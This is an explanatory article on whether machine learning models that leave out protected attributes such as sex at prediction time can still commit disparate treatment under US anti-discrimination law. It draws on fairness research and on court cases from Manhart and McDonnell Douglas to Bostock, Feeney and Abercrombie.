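# Disparate treatment by machine learning models that ignore protected attributes at prediction time

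## What does it mean for a model to ignore a protected attribute, and why would that matter in law?

In United States law, disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability that the law rules out as a basis for certain decisions. Lawyers usually describe it as intentional discrimination, in contrast to disparate impact, in which a neutral practice harms one group more than another without sufficient justification, regardless of intent. Both ideas were developed with human decision-makers in mind, but employers, lenders and public bodies now also rely on machine learning models, programs that learn from past cases to predict the outcomes of new ones. Developers commonly exclude protected attributes from a model's inputs, and many researchers have held that such a model cannot commit disparate treatment.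 Whether they are right depends partly on what these models can do and partly on what "because of" means in law.

### A hiring model, and three ways to leave sex out of it

Suppose a company wants to hire salespeople and has records of the several thousand it employed over the past ten years. For each person, the records list facts the company knew at the time of application, namely years of experience, degree, previous employer and postcode. These facts are the features. The records also show an outcome, such as whether the person met the sales target in the first year. During training, a program searches for a rule that predicts the outcome from the features with as few mistakes as possible on the old cases. A simple rule multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and recommends an interview if the total passes a threshold, and the program finds the weights during training.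 Prediction time comes later, when the finished rule scores a new applicant.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, give the two stages separate names. The "trainer" is the algorithm that produces a rule from the old data, and the "screener" is the rule itself, which scores applicants. They remark that people often overlook the distinction. It matters here because a protected attribute can be used at one stage but not the other, so "the model ignores sex" can describe models built in three quite different ways.

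The company may never have asked applicants their sex. It then has no record of sex to feed into the trainer or the screener, and it cannot directly check whether its rule favours men. Lenders are often in this position, and *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) reports that they usually fill the gap with estimates, such as a probability of group membership based on surname and address. Most techniques for making a model fairer need the attribute during training, and *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) lists the case where it is missing as an open problem.

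A company may know the sex of its past employees from payroll records and delete that column before training. Neither the training algorithm nor the screening model receives the attribute, but the company still has it and can compare interview rates for men and women.

The remaining possibility is the least obvious. The company gives the trainer the sex of every past employee, uses it to shape the rule, and then withholds it from the screener. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, designed a method that works like this. Write d(x) for the score of a person with features x, measured so that a positive number means an interview, and let z be 1 for women and 0 for men, with z̄ the share of women in the data. Ordinary training picks the weights that fit the past best. Their version adds a condition: across the N people in the training data, the average

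(1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) d(xᵢ)

must stay between −c and c, where c is a small number that the developer chooses. This average is the covariance between sex and score. If women tend to score lower than men, it falls well below zero, and the trainer has to move the weights until it comes back within bounds. A smaller c pushes the two groups' interview rates closer together, often at some cost in accuracy. Once training ends, the weights are all that remains, and scoring a new applicant takes only x. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, named methods of this type disparate learning processes: the protected attribute helps to produce the model, but the model does not receive it.

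Someone who saw only the finished rule's inputs could not tell which of these histories produced it, because in each case the inputs are experience, degree, previous employer and postcode, but not sex. Lipton and colleagues call this condition treatment parity. It requires only that the model not take the protected attribute as an input.

### What turns on the legal label

The main federal statute on employment discrimination is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Its central clause, known as the disparate treatment clause, bars employers from refusing to hire a person "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin" (U.S. Code, *Unlawful employment practices*, 1995). According to the official summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), this clause covers intentional discrimination, and a separate provision covers policies that are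 not meant to discriminate but in fact harm minorities disproportionately.

Disparate treatment can be intentional without being hostile. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of an employer who has convincing statistics that women leave the workforce more often than men. If the employer rates women lower for that reason, it is disparate treatment even if the statistics are sound. This is relevant to machine learning because models act on statistical regularities, and their makers will naturally defend them by showing that the regularities are real.

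The standard example of disparate impact is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Disparate Impact*. In September 1965 the power company began letting employees without a high school education transfer out of its labour and coal-handling jobs if they passed two tests, one of general intelligence and one of mechanical comprehension. Neither test was meant to measure the ability to learn any particular job, and the pass marks were close to the national median for high school graduates. The trial court had found that the company's earlier policy of open racial discrimination had ended. The Supreme Court nevertheless held that Title VII could prohibit such requirements because of their effects, and Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991.

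The two kinds of claim proceed differently in court. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the sales company, and its model recommends 300 of the men and 150 of the women. In a disparate impact case, the applicants must show that a particular practice causes the gap. The company can then argue that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". If the model does predict sales, as the company trained it to, the company can cite this as evidence. Even if this defense succeeds, the applicants can still win by pointing to an alternative practice that the company refuses to adopt.

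Section 2000e-2(k)(2) bars an employer accused of intentional discrimination from defending itself on the ground that the business needed the practice. Another part of the section makes a narrow exception for jobs in which religion, sex or national origin is a genuine occupational qualification, but the exception does not cover race. Outside that exception, the company can lose a disparate treatment case even if it proves that its model is excellent at finding good salespeople.

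The disparate treatment label can matter even more for public bodies. The Equal Protection Clause forbids disparate treatment but, as Kleinberg and colleagues note, not disparate impact, which only certain statutes prohibit. If a state agency's model faces only a constitutional challenge, and leaving race out of the inputs is enough to rule out disparate treatment, the challenge fails without anyone examining what the model does.

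### The claim that exclusion is enough

The technical case for the claim is easy to follow. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, say that disparate treatment arises when a system gives different outputs to people who have the same non-sensitive features but different values of the sensitive one. Their formal condition for its absence is

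P(ŷ | x, z) = P(ŷ | x),

where ŷ is the decision, x the ordinary features and z the protected attribute. In words: once we know a person's ordinary features, learning the person's sex should tell us nothing further about the decision. A rule that takes only x passes automatically. Two applicants with identical features get identical scores, because the rule has nothing else to go on.

The paper illustrates this with six imaginary pedestrians, three men and three women, whom the police may stop on suspicion of carrying a weapon. The ordinary features are a suspicious bulge in the clothing and closeness to a crime scene. One classifier stops everybody who has either feature, which means all three men and two of the three women. This is disparate impact under the paper's definition, but nobody is treated differently from a person with the same features. Another classifier stops two men and two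 women, so the rates match, but one of the men it stops has the same features as a woman it lets pass. The paper classifies this as disparate treatment.

*Fairness Constraints*, the earlier paper by the same four researchers, quickly turns the legal idea of disparate treatment into a rule about a model's inputs. It first describes disparate treatment as making decisions based partly on a person's sensitive attribute, then observes that a process without access to the attribute cannot use it. In its formal definitions, compliance means keeping the ordinary features and the sensitive attributes in disjoint sets. The paper concludes that its method avoids both disparate treatment and disparate impact, and a table comparing it with earlier methods marks each one with a tick or a cross for disparate treatment.

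Using a protected attribute such as sex in training and hiding it at prediction time was attractive because it seemed to avoid both disparate impact and disparate treatment. If a company ignores sex altogether, old patterns in the data may carry over into new decisions and produce disparate impact. If it corrects for those patterns by looking at each applicant's sex, it commits disparate treatment.

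In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) describe as popular the claim that models which do not use protected information at prediction time do not exhibit disparate treatment. The machine learning papers they list as making this claim include both Zafar papers and work by Goh and colleagues (2016), Donini and colleagues (2018), Wu and colleagues (2019), Manisha and Gujar (2020) and Perrone and colleagues (2021). They consider the claim legally oversimplified.

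Their list also includes Agarwal and colleagues, which seems to me a stretch too far for that paper.

Agarwal and colleagues never mention disparate treatment in their main text. They make the technical point that their method doesn't need access to the attribute at prediction time, which is useful when the attribute "might not be available". In their own experiments, they even included the attribute as a feature to compare their method fairly with one that needs it.

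Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) report in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* that most scholars of US law have assumed that leaving protected characteristics out of a model's features is necessary and sufficient to avoid disparate treatment, unless someone chose the features in order to disadvantage a protected group. They expect such deliberate choices to be rare. They trace the assumption to the US requirement of either intent or an explicit classification, which European law on direct discrimination does not share.

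Sharma, who works at the lending company Upstart, wrote in November 2026 that developers typically minimise disparate treatment by building models without protected attributes, which is called fairness through blindness or unawareness. Sharma thinks this is not enough for machine learning, because postcodes, surnames and occupations can carry the same information.

### A property of inputs and a finding about reasons

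Anyone with a model's specification can quickly check treatment parity by seeing whether a protected attribute, such as sex, is on the list of inputs. The result does not depend on who built the model, why they chose those features, or who has applied for the job.

To find disparate treatment, a court has to decide why a particular person fared as she did, and a model's list of inputs is only one piece of evidence about that. Lipton and colleagues cite the old literacy tests for voters as intentional discrimination by proxy. An official could run such a test without recording anyone's race, so it would satisfy treatment parity and still be a means of keeping Black citizens from voting. The same is true if the sales manager adds postcode to the hiring model in order to keep out applicants from a Black neighbourhood. Inspecting the inputs cannot settle the constitutional question, which Kleinberg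 and colleagues, paraphrasing the Supreme Court, put as whether someone chose a practice because of its adverse effects on a group or in spite of them.

So the unqualified claim is too strong, and the exception that legal scholars make for deliberate choices is necessary. The ordinary case, in which nobody picked a feature with a group in mind, remains in dispute.

Conversely, a model that uses a protected attribute may be lawful. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a college that requires letters from applicants' teachers, who write weaker letters for students of one race. Only an algorithm that receives race as an input can detect that these students go on to do better than their letters suggest, and adjust for it. Such a model lacks treatment parity, but they think its legal position is not entirely clear.

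The technical argument also guarantees only that people with equal features get equal scores, and those features may reveal the protected attribute. Lipton and colleagues constructed a hiring example in which hair length served largely as a proxy for sex, and Lohaus and colleagues found that some image classifiers trained for equal outcomes learned to separate men from women internally. If a model can infer the attribute, does it matter in law that nobody supplied it? How closely must a feature track a group before using that feature amounts to using group membership, and what evidence would show that a model had done so? A model has no motives of the kind a court looks for in a manager, so it is also unclear whose reasons count and whether using the attribute in training is already a forbidden reason.

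## How do US courts decide that someone was treated differently because of a protected attribute?

Suppose the sales company adds a line to its application form for activities outside work. Its model still has no sex field. In the training data, past employees who had belonged to a women's club missed their sales targets slightly more often, perhaps because managers had given women the poorer territories, so the finished model takes five points off for any such membership. Anna, who captained a women's chess club, scores 57. Without the deduction she would have scored 62, and the company interviews everyone who scores 60 or more. She sues under Title VII for disparate treatment.

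The example is close to a real one. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". Xiang's *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* (2021) cites that report when describing public concern about hiring algorithms.

Anna has to prove that the company rejected her "because of" her sex. The phrase is causal, as Xiang points out, but it does not specify what evidence a judge should look for. Over five decades, courts have developed several ways to decide whether a rejection was because of sex, and how much the missing sex field matters is different in each.

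| Way of proving the claim | What the court asks about | What the missing sex field proves |
|---|---|---|
| Facial classification | The terms of the rule | Defeats the claim, unless some other term of the rule refers to sex |
| Circumstantial evidence about one decision | A person's motive | Supports the employer's explanation, but the applicant can still attack it |
| But-for causation | What would have happened if the applicant's sex had been different | Only that the model has no sex entry to change |
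| Motivating factor | Whether sex was one of the reasons | Some evidence that it was not |
| Pattern or practice | The employer's regular way of deciding | Offers an innocent explanation for a gap between groups |
| Discriminatory purpose under the Constitution | Why officials chose or kept the rule | The challenger usually has to prove purpose from other evidence |

But-for causation and motivating factor are standards for how strong the link between sex and the decision has to be, not separate kinds of lawsuit.

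### Rules that sort people on their own terms

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power used mortality tables showing that its female employees would live a few years longer than its male employees on average. Women's pensions therefore cost more, so the department made women contribute 14.84% more than comparable men. In *Los Angeles Dept. of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII, even though the department was not motivated by hostility to women and the Court did not reject its statistics. The Court held that even a true generalisation about a group does not justify treating an individual as if it were true of her. Many of these women would die as early as the average man, so they would have taken home less pay without drawing a pension for longer.

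The department replied that it had based the higher rate on longevity, not sex. The Court answered that life expectancy depends on many things, and the department had used only sex to set the rate. Chief Justice Burger, dissenting on this point, thought the majority was asking for the impossible, because nobody can know in advance which employees will die early. He argued that a pension plan therefore has to rely on group statistics, and that sex was the only objective feature that reliably predicted longevity.

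Every predictive model judges a person by what happened to similar people. *Manhart* forbids using sex to decide who counts as similar, but it does not forbid making such predictions. A contribution table based on smoking and blood pressure would have been a different case, even if women had paid more under it.

The lack of a malevolent motive does not make a facially discriminatory policy neutral either, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *International Union, UAW v. Johnson Controls, Inc.* (1991). According to Oyez, an online archive of Supreme Court cases, the battery maker Johnson Controls learned that eight employees had become pregnant while their blood lead exceeded the level that the federal safety agency considered safe. It then barred all women from jobs with high lead exposure, except those with medical proof of infertility. The appeals court treated this policy as neutral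 because its stated aim, protecting children not yet conceived, was benign. The Supreme Court disagreed because the company had not applied the policy to men in the same way, despite evidence that lead also damages the male reproductive system.

Lawyers still call these cases intentional discrimination, but it is enough that the employer meant to apply a rule and that the rule sorted people by sex. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove why the employer used that rule.

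However, a rule can use a protected attribute in its calculations without being a facial classification. In *Kentucky Retirement Systems v. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a state plan that credited disabled workers with extra years of service if they had not yet qualified for a normal pension. Workers could qualify through long service or through a combination of age and service, so an older worker could receive less than a younger one with the same record. The majority found that pension status, not age, had motivated the difference. It also said it was leaving intact the rule that a facially discriminatory policy is enough to prove disparate treatment.

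Leaving out an attribute helps a company most against a claim of facial classification. Such a claim fails against the sales company's original model because the model has no term that refers to sex. Anna's claim is stronger because the deduction applies to *women's* clubs. If a manager had written "subtract five points for membership of a women's club" into a scoring manual, Anna could argue that the rule was explicitly based on sex, at least if the club admits only women. It would not matter that most women belong to no such club, since the policy in Johnson Controls counted as sex-based even though it exempted some women.

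The company would reply that nobody wrote this rule. Training produced it as one weight among thousands, and the weight applies to a phrase on a form. In *Manhart* and *Johnson Controls*, managers had knowingly adopted the policies, so neither case settles whether a weight that no one chose or noticed is a policy in the same sense.

### Working out a motive from one decision

Few employers now say openly that they treat women differently. When an employer has not said so, courts usually use the method from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). The plaintiff was a Black mechanic whom McDonnell Douglas had laid off. He then joined protests against the company's employment practices, including one that blocked the roads to its plant. When he reapplied, the company rejected him, citing the protests.

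The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ames v. Ohio Dept. of Youth Services* (2025) restates the steps of a disparate-treatment case. The plaintiff must first present enough evidence to suggest a discriminatory motive. She can usually do this by showing that she was qualified for an open job and that the employer rejected her in suspicious circumstances, a burden the Court calls "not onerous". The employer must then state a legitimate reason. If it does, the plaintiff can try to show that the reason is a pretext, either by persuading the court that a discriminatory reason is more likely or by showing that the employer's explanation is not credible. The plaintiff bears the burden of persuasion throughout.

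Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, had worked for Ohio's juvenile corrections agency since 2004. In 2019 the agency gave a promotion she had sought to a lesbian woman, then demoted Ames and gave her old job to a gay man. The lower courts rejected her claim because, as a member of a majority group, she had not shown "background circumstances" suggesting that her employer was the unusual one that discriminates against the majority. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this extra requirement because Title VII protects "any individual", but it did not decide whether Ames should win. A man who loses an interview because a model rewards membership of women's clubs can therefore sue on the same terms as Anna. Developers who adjust their models to help women or minorities have to consider such claims, and the adjustments also raise other legal questions.

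Anna can easily make an initial case, because she was qualified, the company rejected her, and it went on to interview men. The company then explains that she scored 57, below the cut-off of 60, and that the model predicts sales without using anyone's sex. It may also cite a provision in Title 42 of the U.S. Code that lets employers act on a professionally developed ability test, so long as the test is not "designed, intended or used" to discriminate.

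A plaintiff at this point often tries to show that the employer is lying about its reason, for example by showing that it blamed her lateness but kept men who were late more often. Here the company is telling the truth when it says it rejected Anna because of her score. If the court asks only whether the company is sincere, the company will almost certainly win because its model has no sex field. Anna would do better to ask why she scored 57. The company would have to answer that she had belonged to a women's club, so its legitimate reason would include the thing she is complaining about.

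Justice Thomas, in a concurrence that Justice Gorsuch joined, criticised the *McDonnell Douglas* method on related grounds. He wrote that it has no basis in the text of Title VII and that it can require a plaintiff to prove the employer's stated reason was false, when the statute requires only that sex played a part. This mismatch is unusually visible with a scoring model, because every explanation the model yields can be accurate without settling whether sex played a part in the result.

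Courts also infer motive by comparing the plaintiff with other people. In *Troupe v. May Department Stores* (1994), a Chicago department store had fired a pregnant saleswoman the day before her maternity leave, after morning sickness had repeatedly made her late. Judge Posner, writing for the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, listed the circumstantial evidence that can support a discrimination claim: suspicious timing and ambiguous remarks, better treatment of similar employees who lack the protected characteristic, and an unbelievable explanation for preferring someone else. Troupe lost because she had no evidence that the store would have kept a man with an equally poor attendance record who was about to take a long medical leave. In 2016, the same court held that judges should weigh all such evidence together and not sort it into separate legal tests, but comparisons with similar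 employees remain a standard form of proof.

Comparators are scarce when a human manager makes the decision, because no two employees have quite the same history. A model can score ten thousand men in a few seconds, but treatment parity guarantees that any man whose form matches Anna's on every line will also score 57. The comparator who would help Anna is a man with the same experience and degree who captained an ordinary chess club and scored 62. Whether a court would accept him depends on whether the word "women's" is a real difference between the two applicants or just another way of recording her sex.

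### What would have happened to a man?

In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court held that firing someone for being gay or transgender is discrimination because of sex. The majority applied the but-for causation test, under which courts "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". An event can have several but-for causes. For example, a crash may have happened both because one driver ran a red light and because the other failed to signal. Sex therefore need not be the only or main reason for a decision.

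To apply the test, the Court imagined an employer with two employees, a man and a woman, who are both attracted to men. If the employer fires the man for this and keeps the woman, it has penalised him for something it tolerates in her. The employers objected that they would have fired a lesbian too. The Court held that Title VII protects individuals, so an employer that mistreats one man and one woman because of sex doubles its liability. It cited *Phillips v. Martin Marietta Corp.* (1971), in which a company hired fathers of young children but refused mothers. The company was liable even though it favoured women in its hiring overall.

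One passage of *Bostock* is closely relevant to models. The employers pointed out that they could reject gay applicants without learning anyone's sex. An employer could ask gay and transgender applicants to tick a box on the application form, and a clerk could black out anything that revealed their sex. The Court held that the employer would still violate Title VII "even if it never learns any applicant's sex". It compared this to a form with a single box for applicants who are Black or Catholic. An employer that rejected everyone who ticked that box would discriminate by race and religion without knowing whether a given applicant was Black or Catholic. The Court also observed that nobody could write instructions for ticking the gay and transgender box without using words such as "man", "woman" or "sex".

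The decision-maker in this example satisfies treatment parity but still breaks the law. So under Title VII, a decision can be disparate treatment even if it is made without the protected attribute.

The passage does not help an applicant whose postcode or career gap merely happens to be more common among women. The imaginary employer set out its rule deliberately, and the trait it chose is tied to sex by definition. The Court said that it was not relying on some vague relation between homosexuality and sex, or on a disparate impact. It added that Title VII does not prohibit an employer from firing a woman for lateness if it would have fired a man for it too.

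With a model, it is easy to change a feature of any candidate and see whether the decision changes. Kleinberg and colleagues count this among the advantages of algorithms over human decision-makers. But a model that ignores sex at prediction time has no sex field to change, so it is difficult to choose what to change instead.

The company will propose comparing Anna with a man who submitted the same form. It will argue that he would also lose five points for listing a women's chess club, so sex makes no difference. This comparison has the advantage of changing only the applicant's sex. Anna will answer that if the club admits only women, no man could honestly list it. A man with her record would have captained some other chess club and kept his 62 points.

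Anna's version seems more faithful to the statute, at least for a club closed to men, since the deduction can then fall only on women. But it needs a limit. If changing her sex means changing everything that would have been different had she been born male, then a career gap due to childbirth counts too, and perhaps her degree and previous employer. Most disparate impact would then become disparate treatment, which the lateness example seems designed to avoid. *Bostock* also does not remove the need for intent, so even if Anna wins on causation, she still has to connect the deduction to a decision that somebody made.

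In 1991 Congress added a more lenient standard. Under section 2000e-2(m) of the U.S. Code, a plaintiff can win by showing that a protected characteristic was "a motivating factor" in an employment practice, even though other factors also motivated it. Suppose Anna had less experience and scored 50. Without the deduction she would have scored 55, still too low for an interview. Her sex would not be a but-for cause of the rejection, but it might still be a motivating factor. If the company proves that it would have rejected her anyway, a court can declare the practice unlawful, order the company to stop it and award legal fees, but it cannot award damages or order the company to hire her.

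The missing field is some evidence that sex did not motivate the decision. The managers who built the model may have removed the field in good faith, but its absence is better evidence of their motives than of the reason for the deduction.

The lenient standard does not apply to every discrimination claim. In *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court required but-for causation when an employee alleges retaliation for complaining about discrimination. National Law Review's *'But-For' Causation Under Bostock* describes a March 2020 ruling that plaintiffs suing under Section 1981, a Reconstruction-era statute against race discrimination in contracts, must also show that race was a but-for cause of their injury. An applicant whom a model would have rejected regardless of race could therefore succeed under Title VII and fail under Section 1981 on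 the same facts.

### When the evidence is a pattern

In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the government accused a trucking company of keeping Black and Spanish-surnamed workers out of its better-paid long-distance jobs. Of the company's 1,828 long-distance drivers in 1971, eight were Black and five had Spanish surnames, although these groups made up about 9% of its workforce. Witnesses described more than forty instances of discrimination. The Supreme Court held that the government had to prove discrimination was the company's standard operating procedure, and found that the government had done so. After such a finding, a court presumes that the company turned down each affected applicant for a discriminatory reason, unless the company proves otherwise for that person.

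It was hard to see how so few minority drivers could have got these jobs unless someone was choosing by race, so the gap mattered here as evidence of motive, unlike in a disparate impact case.

Suppose again that the sales company's model recommends 300 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women. This gap is about eight standard deviations from what one would expect if sex had no bearing on the result. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court suggested that two or three would be enough to make chance a doubtful explanation. But the company can offer a different explanation, that the model was never given anyone's sex and the men had more of the characteristics that lead to a recommendation. That is a better answer than the trucking company could give, and it may defeat the inference of motive. The women would then have to rely on a disparate impact claim.

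Employers that automate their decisions also lose a common defense against a charge of systematic discrimination, that any bad decisions were made by a few stray managers. The model deducts five points from every applicant who lists a women's club, so if the deduction is disparate treatment in Anna's case, it is already the employer's standard operating procedure.

### Because of, or in spite of

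If Anna had applied to a state agency, she could also rely on the Equal Protection Clause. Courts apply heightened scrutiny to a rule that explicitly classifies people by race or sex, which means the government has to justify the classification. If the rule is neutral on its face, the challenger must first prove a discriminatory purpose, as the Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976).

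*Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977) set out how courts decide whether officials acted because of race. A developer wanted to build 190 homes for people with low and moderate incomes in a Chicago suburb where 27 of about 64,000 residents were Black, and the village refused to rezone the land. The Court held that race had to be a motivating factor in the decision, but not the sole or main one. Judges could look at how heavily the decision fell on one race, its historical background, the events leading up to it, departures from the usual procedure or criteria, and what officials had said at the time. The village had followed its normal procedure and applied a long-standing zoning policy, and the challengers lost on the constitutional claim.

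Two years later, *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* narrowed the meaning of discriminatory purpose. Massachusetts ranked every veteran who passed a civil service exam above every non-veteran, and more than 98% of the state's veterans were men. Helen Feeney earned the second-highest score for one job but was ranked sixth, behind five male veterans. The Court upheld the law even though legislators must have known how it would affect women. It held that officials must have acted at least in part "because of", and not merely "in spite of", the adverse effects on a group (quoted in Swisher, *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, 2026).

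*Feeney* suggests that a strong correlation is not enough to turn a neutral feature into a protected attribute. Almost everyone who benefited from the veterans' preference was male, but the Court did not treat veteran status as a covert classification by sex. It noted that the law also disadvantaged many men, since most men in the state were not veterans.

Anna's case against the agency would depend on whether its files show that staff noticed the deduction and why they kept it. If they kept it because it reduced the number of women at interviews, she has proof of purpose. If they kept it because removing it made the predictions slightly worse, they acted in spite of the effect, and under *Feeney* she probably loses. If nobody noticed the deduction, her case is even weaker. An audit can change her position, because the Court's definition of purpose also covers officials who *reaffirm* a course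 of action. If the agency receives a report on the deduction and renews the model anyway, it has made a new decision, and a court can examine its reasons.

Scholars disagree about how well this inquiry suits models. Swisher calls the intent doctrines essentially useless here because the decision-maker is a statistical process with no intent, though Swisher grants that developers may have one. Nachbar, in *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021), argues that courts have long had to infer the purpose behind policies that institutions devise and individuals merely apply, and that models pose much the same problem. Nachbar is right about cases with a record of human choices, such as the agency with its audit. Swisher's objection has more force when the deduction is one of thousands that no person looked at.

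### Housing and credit

The Fair Housing Act also forbids refusing to sell or rent "because of" race, sex and other listed characteristics, and courts commonly use the *McDonnell Douglas* steps in housing cases. The Act has no counterpart to the motivating-factor clause, so the standard of causation is less settled. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Act covers disparate impact.

In 2019 the federal housing department, HUD, proposed a rule that, as Xiang describes it, would have let a company defeat a disparate impact claim by showing that its model was predictive and did not rely on substitutes or close proxies for protected characteristics. Leaving out those inputs would then have served as a defense against claims of disparate impact as well as disparate treatment. HUD dropped the provision from its final rule in 2020, saying that it was too early to address algorithms directly.

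The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids creditors to discriminate against applicants "on the basis of" race, sex, marital status, age and several other characteristics. Many courts borrow Title VII's methods of proof in credit cases, but the Seventh Circuit declined to adopt *McDonnell Douglas* in full in *Latimore v. Citibank* (1998). A rejected job applicant can point to the person who was hired instead, but borrowers usually do not compete with one another, so a refusal of credit on its own is much weaker evidence of the lender's motive.

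The credit statute also differs from Title VII in regulating the inputs to a scoring system. It expressly permits a lender to use an applicant's age in a statistically sound credit-scoring model, provided that the model does not count an elderly applicant's age against them. The model can therefore receive a protected attribute at prediction time.

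## Does it matter whether the attribute was declared, perceived or inferred?

Anna never told the sales company her sex, and the company never asked. The employers in *Manhart* and *Johnson Controls* knew which of their workers were women and wrote rules for them. A model without a sex field is more like a manager who has to guess. US courts have ruled on decision-makers who acted on a guess, including some who guessed wrong, and on others who avoided the attribute itself but chose a substitute that would have the same effect. None of these cases involved machine learning, but they are the nearest precedents.

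### Acting on a suspicion

Samantha Elauf, a practising Muslim, wore a headscarf when she interviewed for a job at an Abercrombie & Fitch clothing store. The assistant manager, Heather Cooke, gave her a rating that qualified her for the job, but worried that the scarf would break a dress policy that banned "caps" without defining the term. Nobody asked Elauf why she wore it, and she did not say. Cooke testified that she told the district manager she believed it was religious, though he denied this. He said the policy ruled out all headwear, religious or not, and told Cooke not to hire Elauf.

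The federal appeals court ruled for the company, reasoning that an applicant must ordinarily tell the employer about a religious practice that conflicts with its rules. The Supreme Court reversed in *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Abercrombie & Fitch Stores, Inc.* (2015). Justice Scalia, writing for seven justices, pointed out that the Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to accommodate "known" limitations, but Title VII does not use that word. Title VII "prohibits certain motives, regardless of the state of the actor's knowledge". An employer who rejects an applicant to avoid making a religious exception may have broken the law even if he had only "an unsubstantiated suspicion" that she would need one, while an employer who knows she will need one but rejects her for some other reason has not.

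So an employer can commit disparate treatment even if no one declared the attribute and the employer isn't sure of it. Evidence that the employer was certain helps the plaintiff prove motive, but she can win without it. A company therefore can't defend a model on the ground that it produces only probabilities. If a manager rejects an applicant because a program estimates an 80% chance that she is a woman, he has stronger grounds for his belief than the law requires.

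It is unclear how far the ruling extends beyond religion. Title VII requires employers to accommodate religious practices, which Scalia called "favored treatment", so the company could not defend itself by saying that it banned all hats. The statute contains no similar duty for race or sex, and Scalia allowed that the argument from a neutral policy "may make sense in other contexts". Justice Thomas, dissenting on this point, thought the argument made sense here too, and would not have called the even-handed application of a dress code intentional discrimination.

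In a footnote, the Court also declined to decide whether the employer must at least *suspect* that a practice is religious, since Cooke did suspect it. Justice Alito would have settled the point by requiring knowledge. He wrote that it would be "very strange" to hold an employer liable if the interviewer had no idea that the applicant was Muslim and thought her scarf was an ordinary accessory. The government agency suing on Elauf's behalf had not asked for such a rule.

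Many models and the people who run them resemble Alito's interviewer. Suppose a chain of shops trains a model to predict which applicants will stay for a year, and it learns to give lower scores to those who cannot work on Saturdays. Observant Jews lose points, though nobody at the company has considered religion. On Alito's view they have no disparate treatment claim, but the majority left the question open.

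### When the belief is wrong

To illustrate the rule, Scalia described an employer who thinks that an applicant may be an Orthodox Jew and unable to work on Saturdays. Because Scalia specified that the applicant "actually requires" the accommodation, the example does not cover an employer who is mistaken.

A year later the Court decided a First Amendment case about an employer's mistake. In 2005 Jeffrey Heffernan, a police detective in Paterson, New Jersey, went to pick up a yard sign supporting the mayor's opponent. His bedridden mother wanted it to replace a stolen one. Other officers saw him holding the sign and talking to campaign workers, and the next day his supervisors demoted him to a walking post for his "overt involvement" in a campaign in which he had no part. The lower courts dismissed his suit, reasoning that the city could not have deprived him of a right to political speech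 that he had not exercised.

In *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016), the Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to two. Justice Breyer relied on an earlier case in which a public employer was not liable because it had reasonably but wrongly believed that an employee's remarks were private gossip. He reasoned that an employer's view of the facts should also count when it makes the employer liable. He added that the First Amendment begins with what the government may not do, and that a demotion of this sort frightens other employees even if the supervisors are mistaken about the facts. Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Alito, replied that the law offers no remedy against officials who try to violate someone's rights and fail.

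Breyer's first argument would apply equally well to race or sex, but the others transfer less easily. Title VII forbids treating a person worse because of "such individual's" race or sex, a phrase that refers to the person, not the employer. The argument that threats make people keep quiet about politics is also harder to apply, because people cannot change their race in response to a threat.

Lower courts have disagreed about whether Title VII covers discrimination based on a mistaken perception since 1994, when a federal court in Ohio heard *Perkins v. Lake County Department of Utilities*. The county argued that Arthur Perkins could not complain of discrimination against Native Americans because he was not one. The judge found the evidence about his ancestry too close to call, but held that it did not matter because the county had perceived him as Native American and employers who discriminate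 act on perceived ancestry. Flake (2016), in *Religious Discrimination Based on Employer Misperception*, counts more than two dozen rulings on the issue since then and finds that nearly all of them fall into one of two lines of cases.

The leading case on the other side is *Butler v. Potter* (2004). A postal worker who identified as white said that a supervisor had screamed obscenities at him and accused him of being Indian or Middle Eastern. The court held that Title VII protects members of a protected class, not people mistaken for members. It noted that Congress had covered people "regarded as" disabled in the disability statutes but had included nothing similar in Title VII. Flake reports that later courts have repeated this reasoning, often without acknowledging that any court had ruled the other way. The Fourth Circuit was one of them. In 2011 it issued a four-sentence opinion rejecting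 the claim of a Universalist whose employer had allegedly mistaken him for a Muslim.

Other appeals courts have been more receptive to claims based on mistaken perceptions. In a disability case, the Third Circuit gave the example of an employer who rejects an applicant because he thinks the man is Muslim. The court said this is religious discrimination even if the man is not Muslim. The Fifth Circuit's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. WC&M Enterprises, Inc.* (2007) concerned Mohommed Rafiq, an Indian-born car salesman in Texas whose colleagues called him "Taliban" and "Arab" for about a year after the attacks of September 11, 2001, although he kept telling them where he was from. The appeals court reversed the trial judge, who had dismissed the national origin part of the claim because none of the insults referred to India.

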